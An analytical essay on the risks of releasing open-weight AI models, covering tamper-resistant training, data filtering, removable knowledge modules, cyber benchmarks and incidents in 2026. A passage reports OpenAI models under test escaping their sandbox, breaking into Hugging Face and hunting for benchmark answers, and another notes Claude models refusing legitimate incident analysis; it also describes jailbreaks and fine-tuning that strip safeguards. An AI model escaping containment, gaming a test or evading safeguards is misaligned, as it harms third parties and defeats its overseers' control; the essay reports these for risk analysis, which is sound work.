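How long a released model stays dangerous depends on what the attacker wants to do. Defenders of computer systems keep fixing flaws, so an old model may find only those that have already been fixed. But if a model can help someone make a dangerous biological virus, it can still do so after better models appear, because human biology will be the same.

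Old models can also become more useful after release, when people fine-tune them or connect them to better tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this unused potential a capability overhang and says researchers do not understand it well for open-weight models.

Fast progress supports this reply in one way. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models. If another developer would soon publish an equally capable model anyway, a given release may bring the danger forward by only a few months. But defenders could use those months, and the argument assumes the other developer would not also have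 waited.

#### Society can patch the targets instead

Millions of website owners could update PHP, even though nobody can update an attacker's model. A server with the PHP2Shell fix is protected from those flaws whether the attacker uses an open model, a closed one or none. Fixing the targeted software is the best of the replies for cyberattacks, because the people who write and install the fixes want them to work.

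Fixing vulnerabilities still takes a lot of work. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise in October 2026, when PHP2Shell and other critical vulnerabilities came out within a short time. Lambert takes the strain on the people who respond to attacks as a sign that the system was working, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Whether defenders can fix enough vulnerabilities in time depends partly on how much the same models help them.

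For other dangers, the targets are harder to change. A new vaccine takes months at best, and no patch can remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. So this reply justifies more confidence in releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws than in releasing one that is good at designing viruses.

#### Only marginal risk counts

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that critics often measure the wrong thing. A model may give harmful answers, but the attacker might have found the same answers in a library. What matters is the marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds to what closed models, older models and other tools already make possible. Their framework has six steps, which could apply to GLM-5.2's hacking skills as follows:

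1. Identify the threat, such as criminals using the model to break into small companies' websites.
2. Describe the risk without the model. Criminals already have hacking tools, older open models and jailbroken access to closed ones.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as updates and firewalls.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. CAISI's findings are relevant, but they don't show that criminals did more damage with the model.
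5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The framework exposed weaknesses in some early warnings. Researchers at MIT had claimed that language models could increase the risk of biological attacks, but according to Princeton Engineering (2024), the information they got from open models was widely available, including on Wikipedia. RAND and OpenAI then compared people who used language models with people who used only the internet. According to Stanford HAI, neither study found that the people using language models did significantly better at finding the information needed for a biological weapon.

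Marginal risk is the right measure, but those results are weak evidence about today's models. A model that can build a working attack does more than repeat published information, so a comparison with web search no longer covers what it might add. Anthropic argued in September 2026 that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its argument is at least about a current model.

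The baseline for measuring marginal risk can also rise with every release. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model adds one percentage point to the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds. Each developer can truthfully call its marginal risk small, but together they have raised the chance by ten points, and none of the releases can be undone. A regulator would therefore need to look at the whole series as well as each model.

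#### Who should have to provide the evidence

People who agree to judge open models by their marginal risk can still disagree about what to do when nobody knows how large that risk is. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, weigh proven risks against benefits, and restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Özcan and colleagues instead want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can keep the risks down.

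Irreversibility makes a difference here. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p. If it is safe, publishing it brings benefits worth 10 a year for three years, and if it is dangerous, publishing it causes harm worth 300 and no benefit. Publishing now is worth

30(1 − p) − 300p.

Suppose also that a year of restricted use would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting a year and publishing the model only if it is safe is worth 20(1 − p), because one year's benefit is lost. Waiting is better than publishing at once if p is above about 3.2 per cent. If the developer could recall a dangerous model early enough to limit the harm to 10, publishing at once would be better for any p below 50 per cent.

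These numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. Supporters of early release can argue that p is tiny, that the benefits are much larger, that a year of restricted use would reveal very little, or that a competitor might publish in the meantime. But they can't treat a released model like an ordinary product that its maker can withdraw when evidence of harm appears.

### Making a model safe before release

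If developers can't repair a dangerous model after publishing it, they have to address the danger beforehand. They can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material, make its safeguards difficult to remove, or store dangerous knowledge in a part they can delete. They can also attack their own model before release to see how dangerous it could become.

#### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that a model can't reveal dangerous information it never learned, even after someone removes its refusals. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text without documents related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training, and the filtered models were not noticeably worse at unrelated tasks.

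The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats to see whether they could restore the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Safeguards that other researchers had added after training were less than a tenth as resistant. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the resulting model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training.

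O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if a user puts it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. Filtering removes dangerous knowledge from the model but leaves it able to read and reason about the text it is given.

A newer study also questions the resistance to fine-tuning. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that what a model knows at release does not determine how quickly it can learn what it doesn't know. Different sets of weights can make a model give exactly the same answers, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12, but further training may change one set much faster than another.

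The researchers tested this on two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*, one filtered and one unfiltered. They rewrote the weights of each without changing its answers, then trained it on questions about hazardous biology for 293 updates. They ran each version three times and measured its accuracy on the training questions and on new ones.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
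|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model removed its entire disadvantage of about 10 percentage points on the training questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account. On the new questions, which better test whether the model has recovered knowledge or just memorised answers, the disadvantage shrank from 14.7 points to 6. The remaining gap could be due to chance, since each version had three runs and results varied by about 5 points.

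The experiment also ran for far fewer steps than the original study's 10,000, and Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs. Still, the experiment shows that filtering the data isn't enough for a developer to certify a model as tamper-resistant, because an attacker may be able to choose a form of the weights that the developer never tested.

#### Training that resists tampering

Developers add most other safeguards after the main training. One of these is unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that current unlearning methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods.

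Rosati and colleagues give a small mathematical example of how knowledge can remain in a model's weights after it seems to have gone. Their model is a single number, which starts at 0 and is also the model's answer. One training example moves it halfway towards either +1 or −1, and each later example moves it halfway back towards 0. After ten later examples, the number is 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0005 in size. The answer is now nearly 0, but its sign still shows whether the first example moved it towards +1 or −1.

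In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, checks whether the model's safeguards still work, and adjusts the weights to try to make them more resistant. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and described it as the first to give strong protection against a wide variety of attacks.

Researchers usually measure that protection by counting the fine-tuning steps before the dangerous behaviour returns. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports that ordinary refusals fail after a few steps and TAR after hundreds. According to a review cited in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), developers often report that their new defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best withstand only several hundred when other people test them.

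Hossain and colleagues built a common test so that defences would face the same attacks. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings for each combination, about 7,500 attempts in all. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that were specific and convincing as well as willing. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test, because a compliant model is of little use to an attacker if it has lost much of its knowledge.

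At least one attack succeeded on every model, and the worst score was above 0.74 in all 21 cases. The results for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, show what the defences achieved:

| Version | General knowledge before the attack | Worst harmfulness score after it |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | About 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL, a defence that changes how the model represents harmful content | About 0.45 | 0.87 |
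| TAR | About 0.18 | 0.76 |

CRL made almost no difference to the worst case. TAR helped a little, but it cut the model's score on the knowledge test by more than half before any attack, so few people would want to use the model.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and mostly harmless data. One of them, after the researchers had tuned it for the purpose, cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence that holds only against light tampering could still help honest users, who might otherwise damage a safeguard by accident.

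Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues tested only refusals, not data filtering, so their study neither supports nor refutes O'Brien and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute similarly says people can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes. According to *Media Monitor*, *MIT Technology Review* reported in October 2026 on a recent preprint that found no current approach withstands all tampering attacks.

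A breakable safeguard can still be useful if it makes tampering too expensive for most attackers. But the increase in cost has to be very large. If undoing a safeguard costs $1, making it a hundred times more expensive raises the cost to only $100. AI agents can also do much of the technical work, so an attacker may no longer need to be an expert. The protection also has an upper limit, because once removing a safeguard costs as much as training another model with the same ability, a well-funded attacker can train one instead.

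#### Removable modules

Filtering gives a developer one model, which lacks the dangerous knowledge even for users with a good reason to have it. A vaccine laboratory would need a second model, trained separately at great expense. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both models from one training run. The research company AE Studio developed the method with Anthropic and called it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

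Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains the method. The developer adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on text about virology, for example, it can use its general knowledge to predict the next token, but only the virology module changes. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, which the developer can later delete.

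One experiment with GRAM used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Any combination of the four could be deleted, so a single training run gave 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed the knowledge about as well as filtering it out of the training text, without making the model worse at other things. GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the difference between having a module and not having it grew with the size of the model.

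For an open release, the developer would have to delete the module from the published files, because anyone with the weights could turn a disabled module back on. The developer could then offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through a closed service.

The researchers also tried to restore deleted knowledge with a small amount of further training, and GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. That result is less encouraging if Rosati and colleagues are right that filtering is weak. GRAM is also at an early stage. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model, and the experiments measured how well the models predicted text rather than what they could do.

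Anthropic mentions that some dangerous abilities may depend so heavily on general knowledge that no method, including filtering, can separate the two. That seems especially likely for finding software vulnerabilities. A model found the OpenBSD flaw by combining knowledge of network connections, memory and arithmetic, and removing all of that knowledge would make a programming assistant much worse. Knowledge about particular viruses is probably easier to separate.

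#### Worst-case tests before release

A developer who can't make a safeguard permanent can test the model on the assumption that somebody will remove it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for such testing, because a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI ran such tests in 2025 before it released gpt-oss. Its staff acted as a capable attacker would and fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at hazardous biology and cyberattacks. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance what open models could do. The company said these results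 contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models is more useful for assessing marginal risk, because those models were already available without filters or account checks. People could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, which had both, so an attacker could not rely on o3's full capabilities.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no results from tampering tests. This omission matters more than it would for software, because outsiders who test a model after its release may learn that it is dangerous when it is too late to withdraw it.

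A good result also has limits, because OpenAI's staff could use only the training methods and tools that existed in 2025, while an attacker can use later ones on the same weights. And gpt-oss passed largely because it was less capable than the best closed models. If a stronger model failed, its developer could try to remove the dangerous ability, keep the weights private or release the model in stages. Thinking Machines favours staged release, in which a developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports and goes further as defences improve. The developer can change course at any stage until it makes the weights public.

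## Whether open models help defenders more than attackers

A developer can't take back a published model, but publication could still make people safer overall if the model helps defenders more than attackers, as the balance premise requires. Anderson showed that publishing source code helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions. The question is wider for a model, because people can use it to attack or defend things unrelated to the model or its developer. The answer may therefore depend on what is being attacked, such as a web server or a human body.

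### When publication helps defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when publishing AI research reduces misuse and when it increases it. OpenAI had held back the largest versions of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, and researchers who published similar models argued that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments, which came from debates about disclosing software vulnerabilities, applied to AI.

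In their framework, publication helps attackers or defenders only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people start working on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. The table applies the main questions to models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

| Question | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
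|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the ability anyway? | Many would, from existing tools, jailbroken services or their own experts | Fewer would, because the expertise is rarer |
| Is a model enough to carry out an attack? | Nearly, for someone with a computer and a weak target | No, the attacker also needs materials and laboratory skills |
| Does an effective defence exist? | Usually, in the form of a patch | Not always (there is still no vaccine for HIV) |
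| How hard is it to spread the defence? | Often easy, though forgotten copies stay vulnerable | Hard, because factories have to make it and health workers have to deliver it |

Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that disclosing software vulnerabilities often helps defence, since developers can usually write a patch within weeks and many users receive it automatically. They expected publishing AI research to help defence less, and tentatively argued that it would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Much AI misuse exploits social habits, which developers cannot patch. They did not weigh benefits other than security, such as economic growth, so a publication that harms security on balance could still be worthwhile.

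They also rejected the argument that a release does little harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Every developer can say this, so they thought researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do.

Publishing a model that can find vulnerabilities is less favourable to defenders than disclosing a single vulnerability. If a researcher reports the missing size check in Pixread, the maintainer knows what to fix. If a company instead publishes a model that could find the flaw, defenders still have to run the search, write the patch and get people to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack.

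Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to produce it themselves. For model weights, these are mainly people who can't afford to train a model. Among attackers, an intelligence agency may have its own tools, and a complete novice may not know where to start, although AI agents now do so much of the work that the zone includes less skilled people than before. Defenders have a similar zone. A company with a few good engineers and some hardware may gain the most, since Microsoft can already use Mythos Preview on its own products and a volunteer without a powerful server can't run a very large open model.

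### How far open models trail closed ones

If attackers could do as much with an open model as with the best closed one, defenders would have no head start. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released during most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

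AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, breaking cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, eight required more than ten years' experience, and the other 44 fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

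The institute also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the strongest closed models at hacking. DeepSeek therefore lagged closed models by more than seven months on this test.

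The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length run on the simulated network | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| One task that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One task that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved | $12.50 | $0.28 |

An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs help only on tasks where V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, since 70 runs that all stop at the same step get no further than one. Low prices also help maintainers, who often have no security budget.

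AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the test doesn't show much about how they would do against well-guarded companies. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than those from the 70 tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. On the other hand, it didn't try to get the best performance from the open models, as an attacker might by fine-tuning them. The models' safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and AISI just asked again.

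#### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the strongest closed models. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

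The institutes also asked Kimi K3 to build attacks using 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

These tests were preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from that one benchmark of 41 tasks. Even so, the institutes concluded that the model could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once it had a way in. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the private security company Irregular, reports similar results. Irregular found Kimi K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks, but Kimi K3 solved nothing in the company's hardest set of tests.

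The comparison probably exaggerates how much better off an attacker would be with a closed model. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal who can't get past OpenAI's or Anthropic's filters may therefore find the weaker open model more useful.

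### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model.

Suppose a new closed model finds the Pixread flaw 30 days after the model's release, an expert takes 20 days to check the report, and the maintainer uses the full 90 days to release a patch. The patch then comes out 140 days after the model's release. If open models are ten months behind, users have about 160 days to install the patch before attackers get a similar model. If the lag is five months, they have about ten days. If it is four months, attackers get the open model about 20 days before the patch is released.

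Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes the model as similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks without human help. The defenders' head start had therefore lasted a little under five months. In November, 88 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch.

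Many of those flaws are probably of little use to attackers. But researchers using different AI tools now often find the same vulnerabilities, so GLM-5.3 can presumably find many of them too.

A longer lag would have helped only if defenders had used the extra time. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models away from attackers may divert money and political attention from upgrading vulnerable systems. That is a real danger, but the two policies are compatible, and a delay can provide time for upgrades. The Stimson Center also worries that restricted access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies. This objection is harder to answer, because somebody has to choose who gets early access.

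### What GLM-5.3 can do

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from post-training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports that the model's cyber skills developed faster than the company expected. It gives results for CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks.

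| Model | Weights | CyberGym (%) | ExploitBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Public | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Public | 80.0 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Public | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 83.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6 | 76.5 |

These are the developer's own figures, but its ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match those of AISI and CAISI. GLM-5.3 had caught up with the closed models at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. This suits defenders, because a maintainer has to find and fix a flaw but doesn't have to build a full attack. The advantage may not last long, because GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score was more than double that of GLM-5.2, released only two months earlier.

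#### Z.ai's list of flaws

Z.ai presented the launch as good for defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that on the same day Z.ai opened a website listing vulnerabilities it said its GLM models had found, including some in the Linux kernel and Apache projects. *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technical analysis by the Italian company noze, counts 2,436 findings in 269 projects as of 18 August, of which Z.ai rated 1,097 critical or high. Outsiders could check only the 53 findings whose details were public, about 2 per cent of the list. The other 2,383 were under embargo, as is normal while maintainers prepare fixes.

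If most of the findings are real, GLM models are very useful for finding flaws in other people's software. But GLM-5.3 was not yet available to download when noze read the list, so the list can't show how much publishing that model's weights helped. Z.ai could have run the same searches and kept the model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Z.ai also began a programme called Open Source Shield. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, the company promised to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to its models, arguing that small security teams should not depend on a few sellers of closed models. Z.ai's argument is reasonable because Glasswing's main weakness was that it began with so few participants. But maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle may not want another source of them.

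#### Anthropic's warning

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how well GLM-5.3's safeguards resisted simple tricks. Simulated attackers got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The exact rate matters mainly for casual misuse through a hosted service, since anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

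*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article on an Argentine hosting company's blog, reports that in Anthropic's tests the model GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills, and less than five months later anyone could download a model with nearly the same score.

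Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious users can do, but acknowledge that it can also help people secure their systems. A test of the model's skill can't show which effect is larger, because attackers and defenders get the same skill. The balance depends on how many people use the model for each purpose and how quickly the defenders' fixes reach users.

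AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which Irregular also tested, completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. This may be a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because a company that lets an agent work inside its own network needs it to stay within limits, while a criminal may not care what else it damages.

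### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July 2026 several OpenAI models began attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing them on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. They then searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test.

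Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the models uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers run their code. From there they collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it already used a language model to sort its security alerts.

The staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the intruders had done. They first sent the records to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, so this analysis didn't send the attack data or the stolen credentials outside the company. They finished in hours, and said the work would normally take days.

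*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a column from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents this as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. It is a good example because Hugging Face controlled the model and needed nobody's permission to use it in an emergency. But GLM-5.2 was useful because it would work with attack commands, and attackers want that too. A closed service could also let verified investigators past its filters, though they would still have to send it their data. Hugging Face itself advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers, and adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

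The incident supports the case for open models as defensive tools, but it isn't evidence that many eyes fix models, because nobody had to find or repair a fault in GLM-5.2. The flaws the staff repaired were in Hugging Face's own code for loading datasets, and an attack revealed them.

### Attacks that used open models

Public evidence of serious attacks with open models is thin. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026. This is the closest to a documented case, but the description doesn't establish that the attackers used public weights, because an open-source agent can send its requests to a closed model. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, had judged in June that open models were already extremely useful for running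 attacks, though it was assessing what they could do rather than counting victims.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, looked for attacks linked to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, he found that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

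The lack of reports of very damaging attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, because a wave of them would have been hard to miss. But a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model attacked them. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know whether the attacking model was open or closed. The public learned five days later because OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Z.ai has no records of what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own computers, so public reports will probably miss more attacks with open models than with closed ones.

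No one can yet show from actual and prevented attacks whether open models have helped defenders or attackers more. Defenders' successes are better documented, but defenders also have good reason to publish them.

### Why biology may be different

Amodei uses biology as his main example in Anthropic's reply to the open letter of July 2026. He agrees with the signatories that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejects their view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

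He compares how long attackers and defenders would need. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Protecting people would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

The claim about defence is fairly strong. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, but vaccinating most of the world took much longer. If cases of a new disease double every five days and nothing slows it, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. Even if a model designed a vaccine on the first day, the vaccine would still need testing, manufacturing and delivery to billions of people. AI speeds up the design of such a defence much more than its delivery, whereas a patch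 for PHP can reach a server within minutes of release.

The claim about attack is less certain. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish knowledge that is enough to cause harm from knowledge that an attacker must combine with money, equipment and skill. Growing and spreading a virus takes practical work that a language model can only advise on. The early studies by RAND and OpenAI found no significant advantage from using a model, though they tested much weaker ones. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April 2026, describes the biological risk as more hypothetical than the risk to computer systems. Amodei writes only that models "may" become able to help with such an attack, and wants testers to find out before each release.

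Another good reply is that people can prepare defences before they know which virus is coming. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and better ventilation works against many airborne diseases at once. These measures would reduce the danger from open and closed models alike. They are reasons to worry less about a release, but they don't show that the release helps defenders, because measures like better ventilation don't require access to a model's weights.

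The case for public weights is weaker in biology than in software, even if the attacker's advantage in biology turns out to be small. Openness would help vaccine researchers, who need good models, but there are few enough vaccine laboratories that a developer could realistically check who they are and give them access to a closed service. Millions of people have to defend software, so restricting access would leave out many more defenders.

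The most practical reply is that a developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a published model, perhaps with the removable modules that Amodei mentions, although other people might be able to train that knowledge back in. His argument therefore applies to models that can help with biological weapons, and most open models might never need that ability.

### Commercial interests on both sides

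Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, so they would benefit if governments restricted open ones. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with cyber skills as strong as that model's. Lawfare repeats a claim, from a source Axios described as close to the Trump administration, that every three to five months leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models.

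Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated such a ban. He argues that stopping American businesses from using open models would protect his company from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes three other measures: stopping sales of powerful chips to China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls his position ambiguous, because he praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year.

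Companies that release open models have just as much to gain. Z.ai advertised its list of vulnerabilities on the day it launched the model, and it is adding code audits to ZCode, its programming product. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* accuses closed developers of lobbying against their competitors, but it also calls open release a well-established business strategy.

Concessions that go against a company's interests therefore deserve attention. Anthropic's researchers wrote that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks because of its hacking skills, and acknowledged that it could not control how people used them after release. AISI and CAISI have no models to sell, so their measurements are the most useful evidence of what open models can do. CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, but it ran the Kimi K3 tests with AISI, and anyone with the hardware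 can now download that model's weights and repeat the tests.

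## Independent scrutiny without public weights

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, so outsiders can inspect a model before the public can download it. If skilled inspectors can find most of a model's faults at that stage, publishing the weights adds less to security than the many-eyes argument implies. The developer also still controls every copy then, so it can act on what the inspectors find.

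In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) looked for other ways to reach three goals of open release: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. They expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. For these models they suggested staged release, democratic oversight of developers' decisions, and structured access, in which researchers and auditors use a model under conditions that the developer sets. They accepted that these alternatives have shortcomings. For example, structured access does little to spread control over AI if the developer decides who gets it. But the many-eyes argument depends only on outside evaluation, so an alternative could achieve that and still disappoint people who want open models for other reasons.

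### Five levels of access

| Level | What inspectors can do | Who is left out | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Send prompts and read answers, usually with the operator's filters on | People without an account, and anyone who needs more than answers | Yes, at any time |
| Research access | Depending on the terms, fine-tune the model, measure its activations or test it with the filters off | Researchers without the developer's approval | Yes |
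| On-site access for vetted auditors | Study the weights, training data, internal records and unreleased models | Nearly everyone | Yes |
| Delayed release | Any of the above, for selected partners, before publication | Everyone else, until the release date | Only until the weights are out |
| Full release | Anything the weights allow, for as long as they like | People who can't afford the hardware | No |

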